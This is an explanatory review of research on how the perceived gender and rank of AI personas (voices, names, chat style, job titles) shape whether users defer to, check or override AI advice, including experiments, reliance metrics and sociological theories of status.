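# How the gender and status of AI personas affect whether people defer to, check or challenge them

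## What gives an AI persona a gender and a status, and how is deference measured?

An AI persona is the name, voice, manner and role through which a company presents an AI system to its users. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is a persona, and so is a nameless chatbot that an employer lists in its staff directory as a junior analyst. The software has no gender or rank, but users infer both from cues, not all of which designers chose deliberately.

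Suppose the same assistant is presented in two ways. One version is called Ellie, has a cheerful female voice and offers to help. The other has a formal male voice and the title of senior adviser. Both use the same model, with the same faults, and both tell the user that a contract's notice period is thirty days when it is sixty. Which one would the user be more likely to correct?

People might contradict a helper persona more readily, since a helper is there to take orders. They might also check it less, since friendly help doesn't seem to need checking. Researchers have studied related questions since the 1990s, when Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people applied gender stereotypes to male-sounding and female-sounding computers, as Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* recounts. The broader claim, that people apply social rules to machines without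 thinking, became known as the computers-are-social-actors hypothesis.

Deference means accepting the AI's answer or following its instruction, whether or not it is right. Oversight means checking the AI's work with the power to correct, reject or stop it. A persona that makes people argue more improves oversight only if they argue with answers that are wrong.

### Labels, names, voices and faces

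The simplest cue to gender is a label. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player chooses between cooperating and exploiting the other. The researchers labelled each partner as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. The labels alone led people to apply gendered expectations from human interactions to AI partners.

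A name such as Alexa also gives a persona a gender, though less openly. In 2020 Brookings asked Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana whether they were women, men or non-binary. None of the four claimed a gender, and Siri said in one reply that it was genderless like cacti and certain species of fish. Such replies probably don't undo the effect of a female name and voice, but not everyone sees Alexa as female. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a study in which 20% of participants described Alexa as neutral or as something other than male or female, and half talked about it without gendered language.

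A voice suggests gender mostly through pitch. Men speak on average at about 100 to 120 hertz and women at about 200 to 220, and voices at roughly 145 to 165 are ambiguous. Listeners also respond to formants, the frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates. Men's formants are lower by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2 because their vocal tracts are longer on average. If a designer shifts only the pitch, most listeners may still hear the voice as male or female.

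Mooshammer and Etzrodt ran an experiment with 343 people that crossed three voices (male, female, ambiguous) with three topics (stereotypically male, stereotypically female, ambiguous). On average, people rated the ambiguous voice midway between male and female, but the ratings varied widely and many individuals leaned toward one gender. A voice sounded more masculine when it talked about something people thought of as masculine. Younger listeners heard a more male-like voice. The listener's own gender and stereotypes made no difference.

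An average rating can make a voice seem gender-neutral even when many listeners hear a gender. The makers of Q, a synthetic voice built to be genderless, said that about half of 4,500 listeners rated it as ambiguous, while the other half split evenly between male and female, which makes the average neutral. Ratings also depend on the answer options, because listeners tend to assign a gender to ambiguous voices when they must choose between "male", "female" and "other", but report ambiguity when they can use a graded scale.

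Bodies and avatars (the figures that represent assistants on a screen) can also suggest a gender. Pepper is a humanoid robot whose maker intended it to be androgynous. People in an Irish study tended to match its appearance with a female voice, while people in Japan have perceived it as a boy. In another study, researchers gave Pepper a voice they had designed to be gender-ambiguous, but 64% of the 50 participants perceived the robot as male. Mooshammer and Etzrodt suspect the voice was the cause, because its designers had varied the pitch but ignored the formants.

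An AI's perceived gender can also depend on the role the user has in mind for it, even when the system itself doesn't change. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025) notes that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male, but that this can flip when someone emphasises abilities that people think of as feminine, such as emotional support.

### Gender in plain text

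Writing style alone can give a text chatbot a gender, even if it has no name, face or voice. Politeness and hedging, for example, might make it seem feminine.

Linguists have argued since the 1970s that women use more politeness, hedges and indirect requests than men. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), in its literature summary, describes the measured differences as robust but dependent on context. The size of the real difference hardly matters for a persona, because a chatbot that hedges has a feminine cue if users believe hedging is feminine.

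This is awkward for designers, because "I may be wrong about this, please check" is a hedge, but it is also what an honest system should tell users when its answer is uncertain.

*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) is the most thorough study of style. The researchers recruited a representative sample of US adults in October 2026 and analysed data from 1,060 of them. Each person had five three-minute text chats, all with the same model (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5), and knew from the start that the partner was an AI. Before each chat, the researchers briefly instructed the model to perform at one of seven levels, from "very masculine" (0) through "neither masculine nor feminine" (3) to "very feminine" (6). They also assigned a topic at random: commuting, relationships, sports or nothing in particular. After each chat, the participant rated the partner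 on the same seven-point scale and explained the rating.

Across 5,264 conversations, the ratings followed the instructions but were more moderate, so a partner instructed to be "very feminine" came across as somewhat less than very feminine. Ratings for neighbouring levels overlapped a lot. Partners instructed to be masculine were rated most masculine when they talked about sports and least masculine when they talked about relationships.

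With so little guidance, the models in the transcripts wrote longer replies when told to be feminine, with "aww", "oooh" and the occasional "sweetie", and short, direct ones when told to be masculine. One participant called a very masculine Mistral partner a "gym bro". Reactions to both styles were mixed. Some people found the feminine partners warm and others found them annoying or infantilising, while the masculine partners seemed logical to some and rude to others. What a partner said could also affect its perceived gender more than its style did. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and reminded them of a husband or brother.

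The result for the neutral personas matters most in practice. When the researchers told the models to be neither masculine nor feminine, participants gave them an average rating of 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of 3. This rating followed an explicit instruction to be neutral, so it doesn't measure how people perceive these models when nobody mentions gender. But it fits the earlier reports about ChatGPT, and it suggests that taking the gender out of a persona is harder than deleting the name. Women rated the neutral partners as slightly more masculine than men did, though at p = 0.047 that difference could easily be noise.

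Fadaei and colleagues established that style alone can lead people to see an AI as having a gender. But participants had to rate gender after every chat, which surely made them look for it, and ordinary users may notice it much less. The experiment also didn't test whether perceived gender changes how much people defer to an AI, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer.

### Cues to rank

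Assigned status is a persona's rank relative to its user, which can be subordinate, peer or superior. A job title is the most direct way to set it, and the same model can be called an "intern", a "colleague" or a "chief medical adviser". A firm can also set status by giving the AI a place on the organisation chart, as happens under employee framing, where the firm describes the AI as a member of staff instead of a tool.

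Tone is a subtler cue, and the same wording can signal both gender and status. Charles Hannon, who studies gender and status in voice interfaces, points out that women use "I" words more often than men do, and that people in the lower position in a relationship use them more often than those above them. A chatbot that often says "I think" and "I'm sorry" can therefore seem both more female and more junior. Stereotypes also link gender and status, because people judge others mainly on warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability), and the stereotypes credit women with warmth and men with competence.

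If users argue more with cheerful Ellie than with the formal male adviser, the cause could be the gender, the title, the cheerfulness or some mixture. An experiment that changes all of them at once can't separate their effects. Testing presented gender alone requires keeping the wording and title the same, while testing status alone requires keeping the voice the same. Commercial products have mixed these cues. Samsung once described the female voice option for its assistant Bixby as "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male option as "assertive" and "confident", but later removed the descriptions.

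### From female defaults to a voice menu

Siri launched in 2011, and Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant followed by 2016, all with female-sounding default voices. By Brookings' figures, these four made up an estimated 92.4% of the US market for smartphone assistants, so for a few years people who talked to an AI were mostly giving orders to a woman's voice. Smaller products were similar. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice.

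The best-known criticism came in May 2019 with EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could*, a policy paper and two think pieces produced by UNESCO, the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that promotes digital skills for women and girls. The title was Siri's stock reply to a sexual insult. *I'd Blush if I Could* argued that an obliging female voice, available at the touch of a button and polite under abuse, teaches people to expect women to behave the same way. It called on companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage insults (UN News, *Are robots sexist?*). It also recommended exploring voices that sound "genderless" (MIT Technology Review, *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes says UN study*).

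Companies defended their use of female voices by saying that customers prefer them. Amazon said its research had found female voices more sympathetic and pleasant. UNESCO responded with research suggesting that people prefer a female voice when it is helping and a male voice when it is making authoritative statements. One of its examples was early car navigation systems, which give orders and almost always had male voices. BMW recalled a model with a female voice in Germany in the late 1990s after drivers complained about taking directions from a woman. Another example was Japanese brokerages, which used a female voice to read out stock quotes and a male voice to confirm trades.

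This evidence about deference is suggestive at best. It shows what companies thought customers would accept from each kind of voice, but it includes no experiment on whether users are more likely to correct a mistake when they hear it in a female voice.

Google and Apple both changed how their assistants' voices are chosen. By 2020 Google was assigning its assistant's default voice at random and naming the options after colours, while Siri still defaulted to a female voice in about 27 of the 34 language settings that offered both female and male voices. Starting with iOS 14.5, Apple made owners of new phones pick a voice and added two more to choose from, according to The Verge's *How to change Siri's voice in iOS 14.5*. It later added a gender-ambiguous option in English.

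The August 2026 test version of iOS 27 had seven American and four British Siri voices, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026), and owners of recent devices could also adjust how fast and how expressively each one speaks. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 beta now lets you customize Siri's pace and expressivity* describes the options as still being male and female voices with regional accents. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* discusses an essay by the law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa, who argues that assistants' default options are often feminine and names Alexa and Siri among those that companies have coded as female.

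Because of this history, participants in 2018 were used to assistants with female voices and would have found a male voice unusual, so some of the effects that researchers attributed to gender in older experiments may have been due to familiarity. With text chatbots, the association may run the other way, since people tend to assume ChatGPT is male.

### How researchers measure deference

In most experiments on AI advice, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results for experiments that used people's behaviour to measure whether they rely on AI when they should. Of the 22 that qualified, 20 used this two-step procedure.

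The switch rate is the share of decisions that people change after they see the AI's advice. It needs careful interpretation because participants who already agreed with the AI have no reason to change their answer. The agreement rate, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, is an even cruder measure because it includes answers that participants would have given without the advice.

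For numerical questions there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a user guesses that a town has 40,000 residents, the AI's figure is 60,000, and the user settles on 50,000. The weight of advice is the user's shift (10,000) divided by the gap between the first guess and the AI's figure (20,000), or 0.5. A user who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. If the first guess already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and researchers have to drop the case. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so if the town really has 41,000 residents, the user still scores 0.5 despite moving away from a guess that was only 1,000 off.

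Some other measures account for whether the advice is correct. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and researchers usually report it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. An override is any decision against the AI's recommendation, so a count of overrides, like a count of switches, doesn't show whether the decision was right. Error detection is noticing that a particular answer is wrong, and it can happen without an override, or an override without it. An employee may notice an error in the senior adviser's answer but accept it anyway, which is the most worrying kind of deference, and another may override a correct answer out of irritation.

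Overreliance can be hard to identify because a user who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have been swayed by it, or may have already made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. For studying personas, relative self-reliance is the more interesting measure because it shows whether users give up a right answer they already had.

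The drawback is that people must answer before they see the advice, whereas in much everyday use they ask an assistant because they don't yet have an answer.

Interrupting a voice assistant is a way of refusing to let it keep talking, whatever the user later decides. Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, built assistants that made deliberate mistakes in a feminine, masculine or gender-neutral voice, and observed interruptions along with people's ratings. Interruptions are hard to fake and easy to count, but they are ambiguous, because people cut in when they are bored or already know the answer as well as when they have caught an error.

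### Why a trust rating won't do

Many researchers ask people how far they trust each persona, which is much easier than measuring what people do. The answers are useful, but they measure an attitude rather than whether people rely on the persona. Someone may distrust a system but follow it because there's no time to do anything else. Someone else may rate a system highly because it keeps agreeing with them, and that rating doesn't show how they would respond to its errors. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately, and that adding them to behavioural measures doesn't necessarily predict reliance any better.

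People are also poor at reporting how they treat machines. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, cite research in which people treated computers as social actors without realising that they saw them as human-like. To get around this, the team asked more than 12,000 Americans for a one-sentence metaphor for AI and scored each one for warmth, competence and human-likeness. Those scores, together with the type of metaphor, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. But trust and willingness were also measured by survey, so the study relates people's answers to each other, not to their behaviour.

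Gender makes the problem worse because people know what they are supposed to think about it. One participant in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment took football as a masculine cue, then reconsidered: "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman." Someone who keeps a stereotype out of a rating may still act on it later, when a female voice gives an answer that sounds slightly wrong.

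### A hundred questions

Behaviour can mislead as well, if the researcher counts the wrong thing. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The user can accept each answer or reject it, and rejecting it means choosing the other one. So the user scores a point for every right answer accepted and every wrong answer rejected. Compare three users:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Score |
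|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 86 | 78 |
| Warier | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 76 | 72 |
| Discerning | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 80 | 84 |

The warier user defers least, so a study that counted only agreement or overrides would rate this user the best overseer of the three, despite their having the worst score. The warier user catches two more errors than the trusting user but rejects eight more correct answers. Both accept right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the warier user is no better at telling them apart, only more inclined to reject answers. For the discerning user, the gap is 50 points.

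A fourth user who accepted everything without reading it would score 80, more than the trusting user or the warier one. With an AI this accurate, someone who rejects a tenth of its right answers must catch more than 40% of its errors to outscore a user who checks nothing.

Indiscriminate doubt does more harm the more accurate the AI is. If a change of persona makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and the AI is 80% accurate, then for every 100 answers they reject on average eight more correct ones and two more wrong ones. At 50% accuracy they reject five more of each, so the losses and gains cancel out. At 95% they reject 9.5 more correct answers and 0.5 more wrong ones.

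It also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, whereas the score weights all mistakes equally. In a hospital, accepting a wrong dose may be far worse than rejecting a right one and looking it up again. The trusting user accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones, while the warier user accepts 12 and rejects 16. If a wrong acceptance does more than four times the harm of a wrong rejection, the warier user does better than the trusting one, and a persona that merely made people more contrary would be worth having. The discerning user does better than both at any ratio.

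## Why might people apply gender and rank to a machine?

The names and titles might affect whether users question the thirty-day notice period, even though users know that Ellie isn't a woman and that the senior adviser has no real seniority. Researchers have several explanations, one of which comes from research on computers. The others concern stereotypes, status and power among people, so they apply here only if people respond to machines in the same way.

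### Computers as social actors

According to the computers-are-social-actors hypothesis, people automatically apply gender and rank to machines. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that everyone treats computers and television much as they treat other people, and that thinking about it doesn't make them stop. They attributed this to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human, so people evolved quick reactions to social cues and never needed a way to switch them off for machines.

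Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested the idea on gender, with 40 participants and voice as the only cue. A tutor computer with a recorded male or female voice taught participants about topics including love and relationships, and computers and technology. Another computer, with a different voice, then praised the tutor's performance. The researchers looked for three gender stereotypes and found all of them. For example, participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about relationships and less informative about technology, and they found praise more convincing in a male voice. Nobody had misled them about where the voices came from. Afterwards they all said that the voice's gender had made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

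The experiment was small and measured only opinions. It showed that a voice can change what people think of a computer, but it didn't test deference, because nobody had to accept or reject the tutor's answers.

The closest early evidence on rank comes from a study of dominant and submissive behaviour. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) randomly paired 48 people with a computer that behaved in one of these two ways, and people could tell which kind they had from a few minimal cues. Dominance isn't the same as rank, though, since a junior employee can also behave dominantly.

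The hypothesis that people treat a female-presenting AI the way they treat women is incomplete without an account of how people treat women who give them advice.

### Warm but less competent

According to the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues introduced in 2002, how warm and competent a group seems depends on its social position. People tend to see groups that compete with them as cold and groups with high status as competent. A group that has low status and doesn't compete therefore seems warm but less competent. Common stereotypes of elderly people and housewives fit this pattern. People are often willing to help members of these groups but also overlook them.

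A female assistant persona seems likely to get the same treatment, because it serves the user, ranks below the user and competes with nobody. *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024) cites a 2020 study in which people rated a female-voiced assistant as more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. *Constructing Stability* (Bianchi and Walker, 2026) describes experiments in which sociologists found the same pattern with groups that had meant nothing to participants beforehand. When participants learned that one group had more resources than another, they came to see the poorer group as less capable but more likeable.

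The model's prediction about checking is ambiguous. Doubts about Ellie's competence give users a reason to check the contract, but confidence in its good intentions may lead them not to bother. Competence probably matters more here, because a wrong notice period is a failure of ability. Warmth may matter more when users worry about motives, as they might with a shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own products.

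### How gender becomes influence

Status characteristics theory makes a more exact prediction. The sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed it in the early 1970s to explain why some members of a group have more say than others before anyone knows who is good at the task. A status characteristic is a trait that leads people to expect more or less ability from someone. These traits can be specific, such as skill at mathematics, or diffuse, such as gender and education. People treat diffuse traits as signs of general ability.

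Bianchi and Walker use the example of a man and a woman working on mathematics problems together. According to the theory, this is what happens:

1. The two differ in gender, so gender becomes noticeable to both of them.
2. A widely shared belief links being male with greater general ability.
3. Unless something shows that gender is irrelevant, both assume that it applies to mathematics too. The theory's name for this is the burden of proof, because the link stands until someone disproves it.
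4. Both form expectations, mostly without being aware of it, about how well each of them will do.
5. The man gets more credit for what he contributes and gives way less often when they disagree.

The woman may act on these expectations even if she rejects the stereotype, because people also go by what they think everyone else believes.

Researchers measure influence with P(S), the probability that someone stays with their own answer when a partner disagrees:

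P(S) = m + q(e_self − e_other)

Here m is how often people in this population keep their answer when neither partner has an advantage, and the two e terms are the expectations for oneself and the partner. The factor q is how strongly expectations affect behaviour in the situation, and is higher when people care more about getting the answer right.

Researchers calculate the expectations by counting the links that connect a person's trait to success or failure at the task. A single diffuse characteristic such as gender creates one path with four links and another with five. Longer paths count for less, and by convention these two have strengths of 0.1358 and 0.0542. Combining them gives 1 − (1 − 0.1358)(1 − 0.0542), or about 0.183. The advantaged person has an expectation of +0.183 and the disadvantaged person −0.183, so the gap is 0.365.

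For m and q, Bianchi and Walker ran an experiment with an invented trait called "response style". They asked female students to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then told each student that her choices showed her style was either S2 or Q2 and that her partner had the other one. They then showed her examples in which S2 people did well and Q2 people badly at an unrelated puzzle about surviving on the Moon. Next, the student worked on a new task with the partner, who was really a recording. In one version, they judged which of two black-and-white patterns contained more white. The partner disagreed with the student on 20 of 23 trials.

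In the data, m = 0.64 and q = 0.40. For a student with the favoured style, P(S) = 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.365, or about 0.79. For a student with the other style, P(S) = 0.64 − 0.40 × 0.365, or about 0.49. Out of 20 disagreements, the first student keeps her answer about 16 times and the second about 10 times.

The four groups in the experiment came close to these values, at 0.75 and 0.82 for the favoured style and 0.49 and 0.50 for the other. This supports the formula less than it appears to, because the researchers estimated m and q from the same data, and a line fitted to two status levels always passes through both averages. The main finding is that an invented label and a few made-up examples changed how often people gave way by 29 percentage points. In earlier experiments q was nearer 0.2, which would put the two probabilities at about 0.71 and 0.57.

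When the students did a different task with a new partner, those with the favoured style still kept their answers more often, though the difference shrank to about 18 points. A company that calls its chatbot a junior analyst may be giving it a similar label.

If the formula held for AI personas, with these values of m and q for everyone, a man would keep his answer 79% of the time against a female-presenting AI and 64% of the time against a male-presenting one. A woman would keep hers 64% and 49% of the time. Both would keep their answers about 15 points more often against the female-presenting AI, but women would defer more than men to either persona. Cues can also add up or cancel out. Suppose a junior title were a second characteristic as strong as gender. A man would then keep his answer about 91% of the time against a female-presenting junior AI, so the title would add about 12 points,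 slightly less than gender did. With a male-presenting junior AI, a woman's disadvantage from gender would cancel her advantage from rank.

Status researchers began running such experiments with AI partners in 2026, but the parameters above come from 100 women with human partners. Bianchi and Walker recruited 134 people and excluded 34, for reasons that included being suspicious and not treating the task as a joint one. They did this because the theory covers only people who want to get the answer right and who take their partner's views into account. People who treat an AI as a colleague may meet the second condition, but those who use it like a search box may not, and the theory would then not apply to them. That alone might weaken the effect of a persona's gender when the AI is framed as a tool.

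Like the weight of advice, P(S), the proportion of disagreements in which a person keeps their own answer, doesn't measure whether that answer is right. A man who keeps his answer 79% of the time when a female-presenting AI disagrees with him will keep many wrong answers.

### Feeling powerful

Research on power and advice focuses on how users feel about their own judgment. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, Morrison and colleagues (2011) proposed that power makes people more confident, and that confident people see less need for advice. They acknowledged that the opposite was also plausible, because powerful people are good at focusing on information that helps them reach their goals.

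In the first of four studies, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power at work, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. Those who rated themselves as more powerful took less advice, according to their coworkers, but the link was weak. The raw correlation was −0.09, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, time working together and whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. Coworkers also said that the people they considered good leaders took more advice.

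The second study measured behaviour. Sixty-three students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities, saw another student's estimates and could then revise their own. The other student's estimates were the correct figures, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, the students moved 45% of the way toward them (a weight of advice of 0.45). For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how powerful they felt, they moved about 6 percentage points less.

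Because the advice was correct, giving it less weight left a larger error. The students' first guesses were off by about $9,100 on average. Moving 45% of the way to the right answer reduces an error of that size to about $5,000. A student who felt two points more powerful would move only 33% of the way and still be off by about $6,100.

The researchers only measured power in these two studies, so the results can't show that it caused people to take less advice. In the other two studies they manipulated power, and participants with more of it again took less advice. In the fourth study, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

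A user who ranks above an AI may therefore ignore it when it is right, which is underreliance. This mechanism differs from status characteristics theory, in which users give less weight to the AI because they expect less from it. In the tuition study, students who felt powerful didn't think less of the adviser, and power still mattered after the researchers controlled for opinions of the adviser. If the problem is users' overconfidence, making an assistant seem more competent may not solve it.

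But See and colleagues studied people's general sense of power in their lives, and the adviser in the tuition study was a fellow student. That study doesn't show that being put in charge of a chatbot makes anyone feel powerful. A chief executive may ignore an AI whatever its title, and a trainee may listen to one called an intern. Calling an AI an employee could also lead supervisors to check it less, if they feel it shares the blame for its mistakes.

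A related study of AI advice concerns expertise instead of rank. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The advice was always appropriate, but people who considered themselves experts accepted it less and less as the decisions went on. The researchers attributed this decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgment. The decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions.

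### Do these habits carry over to machines?

The evidence that people treat computers socially has become less secure since the 1990s. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated one of the best-known experiments behind this hypothesis, a 1994 test of whether people are polite to computers. In both versions, a computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to be nicer about someone who asks for their opinion face to face, so if they are polite to computers, they should give higher scores on the same computer.

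In 1994, with ten people in each group, the average scores were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Heyselaar followed the original script with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 on both. She thinks people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even experienced users mostly used computers to write documents and emails, so a computer that taught and praised them was new.

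Heyselaar also mentions a less damaging explanation. People now tend to assume that computers are connected, so they may have been polite on both computers in case the tutor could see their answers. Both new scores fit this explanation, since they are close to the polite score from 1994 and well above the more candid one. Comparing Dutch students in 2022 with Stanford students three decades earlier is risky, though, and Heyselaar didn't ask participants what they had assumed. The study also tested politeness, so it can't show whether people still apply gender stereotypes to machines.

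Jones and Zellou tested gender directly with an updated version of the 1997 tutoring experiment. Each of 85 American students heard a male and a female voice, one giving facts about love and relationships and the other giving facts about computers and technology. All the voices came from Amazon's text-to-speech service. The voice's gender had no significant effect on how many facts the students recognised afterwards, or on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likeable they found the tutor. The result closest to the 1997 pattern was a slight tendency to find the female voice more helpful on relationships, which could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

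The students showed no clear gender bias toward the machine tutor, but they did penalise it for a foreign accent. The half who heard voices with a Castilian Spanish accent rated it as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than the other half did. Difficulty understanding the voices probably wasn't the reason, because the text was on the screen and these students remembered the facts about as well as the others.

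This result counts against any claim that people have simply stopped treating machines socially. Gender stereotypes may have weakened while prejudice about accents hasn't, or years of Siri and Alexa may have made female voices unremarkable. But all 85 students attended one Californian university and 61 of them were women, so the result may not apply widely. As in the 1997 study, nobody had to act on the tutor's advice.

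*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to a human partner and to an artificial one, such as a chatbot or robot, that performed equally well. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People rated the artificial partners as less competent (−0.46) and less likeable (−0.35), and behaved less generously toward them (−0.65). But they relied on artificial and human partners about equally (−0.02), and there was almost no difference in social alignment (−0.004), which includes taking advice.

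People deferred to machines about as readily as to humans, even though they rated the machines as less competent and likeable. This is another reason not to use ratings as a stand-in for behaviour. The gaps in ratings were much smaller, and not statistically significant, in studies where the human and the machine looked alike.

Still, the meta-analysis can't show whether people apply gender and rank to machines. It compared machines with humans, not female-presenting machines with male-presenting ones. Its averages could be the same even if people relied on machines as much as on humans but ignored the machines' gender completely. None of the studies it covered used generative AI.

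### Novelty or human-likeness

In defence of the hypothesis, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that a desktop computer is the wrong thing to test, because chatbots are still new and give much richer social cues. Heyselaar's computer, like the one in the original study, had no voice or face and called itself "this computer". It was both familiar and short of human cues, so either could explain her result.

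If novelty triggers social responses, the effects of a persona's gender and rank should fade as people get used to chatbots, and experiments from 2026 may overstate the effects in 2030. If human-likeness triggers those responses, the effects should persist or grow as voices and conversation improve. The accent result slightly favours the human-likeness explanation, because voice assistants were not new to students in 2024.

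People may also learn separate habits for machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised form of the hypothesis in which people who use machines often develop social rules specific to them, and these gradually replace the rules they use with humans. A user might then distrust a cheerful female voice because it reminds them of an old assistant that often failed to set timers, regardless of their views about women. This would look like gender bias in an experiment on advice, although experience with bad software would have caused it.

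The table assumes that people do carry their habits over to machines.

| Account | Female-presenting AI | Subordinate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Users treat it as they would treat a woman in the same role | Users treat it as they would treat a junior colleague |
| Stereotype content model | Users like it more but think it less able; they may check it more or less | Much the same, as long as it seems helpful and doesn't compete with them |
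| Status characteristics theory | Men and women both keep their own answers more often than with a male-presenting AI | Users keep their own answers more often if they take low rank as a sign of low ability |
| Power and advice | No prediction from the AI's gender | Users take less of its advice, even when it is right, if ranking above it makes them feel powerful |

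## Is advice from a female-presenting AI followed less?

Status characteristics theory predicts that people follow advice less when it comes from a female-presenting AI, but the most direct test so far found no difference. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented at the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026, reports two experiments. In the first, each participant worked on a decision-making task with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. Participants were influenced less by women than by men, as in earlier sociological research, but a female AI influenced them as much as a male AI or a man did. The second experiment used two types of task to check whether the first result depended on the task, and the AI's gender again made no difference.

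The first experiment is much more informative because it also included human partners. When an experiment finds no effect of an AI's gender, the participants may not have been paying attention, or the task may have been so easy that nobody needed a partner. In this experiment, participants showed a bias against women, so the same setup could presumably have detected a bias against female AIs too.

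But only the abstract is public, and it gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. A clear gap for humans and a smaller, statistically insignificant gap for AIs would fit the abstract, and those two gaps might not differ significantly from each other. Participants may also have found the AI's gender easier to ignore or forget because, unlike a human partner's gender, it wasn't a fact about a real person.

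If the result holds up, it is hard to explain with status characteristics theory. Under the theory's formula for P(S), an AI's gender would still matter even if people expected a lot of AI. Suppose that being an AI were a second status characteristic, as strong as gender and in the AI's favour. With the same values of m and q as before, people would still keep their own answers 12 to 15 percentage points more often against a female-presenting AI than against a male-presenting one. The gap would vanish only if gender dropped out of the calculation, presumably because people don't see a machine's gender as a sign of its ability. The researchers similarly conclude that AI operates outside traditional status hierarchies.

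People don't always follow female human advisers less, either. In *Are Women Blamed More for Giving Incorrect Financial Advice?* (2024), a nationally representative sample decided how much to invest in real start-ups after receiving advice from a female or male professional. Before the investment results were known, people followed women and men equally often. *¿A quién hacemos caso?* (Cubel and Mahovshy, 2026) did find a difference in business and financial decisions, but only women gave less weight to advice from a woman. In those decisions, people gave advice more weight when they didn't know the adviser's gender. Finding no gap for AI would therefore be more surprising in some tasks than in others.

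In Posard's (2014) *Status processes in human-computer interactions*, people worked on a gender-neutral task with a computer partner described as a man called James or a woman called Julie. Participants rated the two equally for performance but thought James would cost more to buy. The Institute for Gender and the Economy reports in *Are computers named James worth more than computers named Julie?* that Julie's estimated value was 25% lower, and suggests that mentioning money may have reminded participants of inequalities in the labour market. That seems plausible, since someone can think Julie is as good as James and still guess that the market would pay less for her. But these performance ratings and price estimates don't show whether people would give way to either computer in a disagreement.

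### What 4,300 phone calls can rule out

A null result can at best show that an effect is probably smaller than a certain size, not that it is exactly zero. That size depends mostly on how many people took part. With n people in each of two groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/n) standard deviations on either side of the estimated difference. That is 0.06 standard deviations with 2,150 people in each group, but 0.44 with 40, so an experiment of the smaller size could easily miss a medium-sized effect.

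The second figure is roughly right for the largest experiment on this question. *The Sound of Persuasion*, from researchers at Brigham Young University, reports that 4,300 people talked on the phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers randomly gave each agent a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and used the same prompt for all of them, which was meant to hold the arguments constant. In ordinary life, men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different, so it's hard to tell whether a man who persuades more people does so because of his voice or his arguments.

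Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* reports that male and female voices were equally persuasive overall. However, female voices, but not male ones, were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes.

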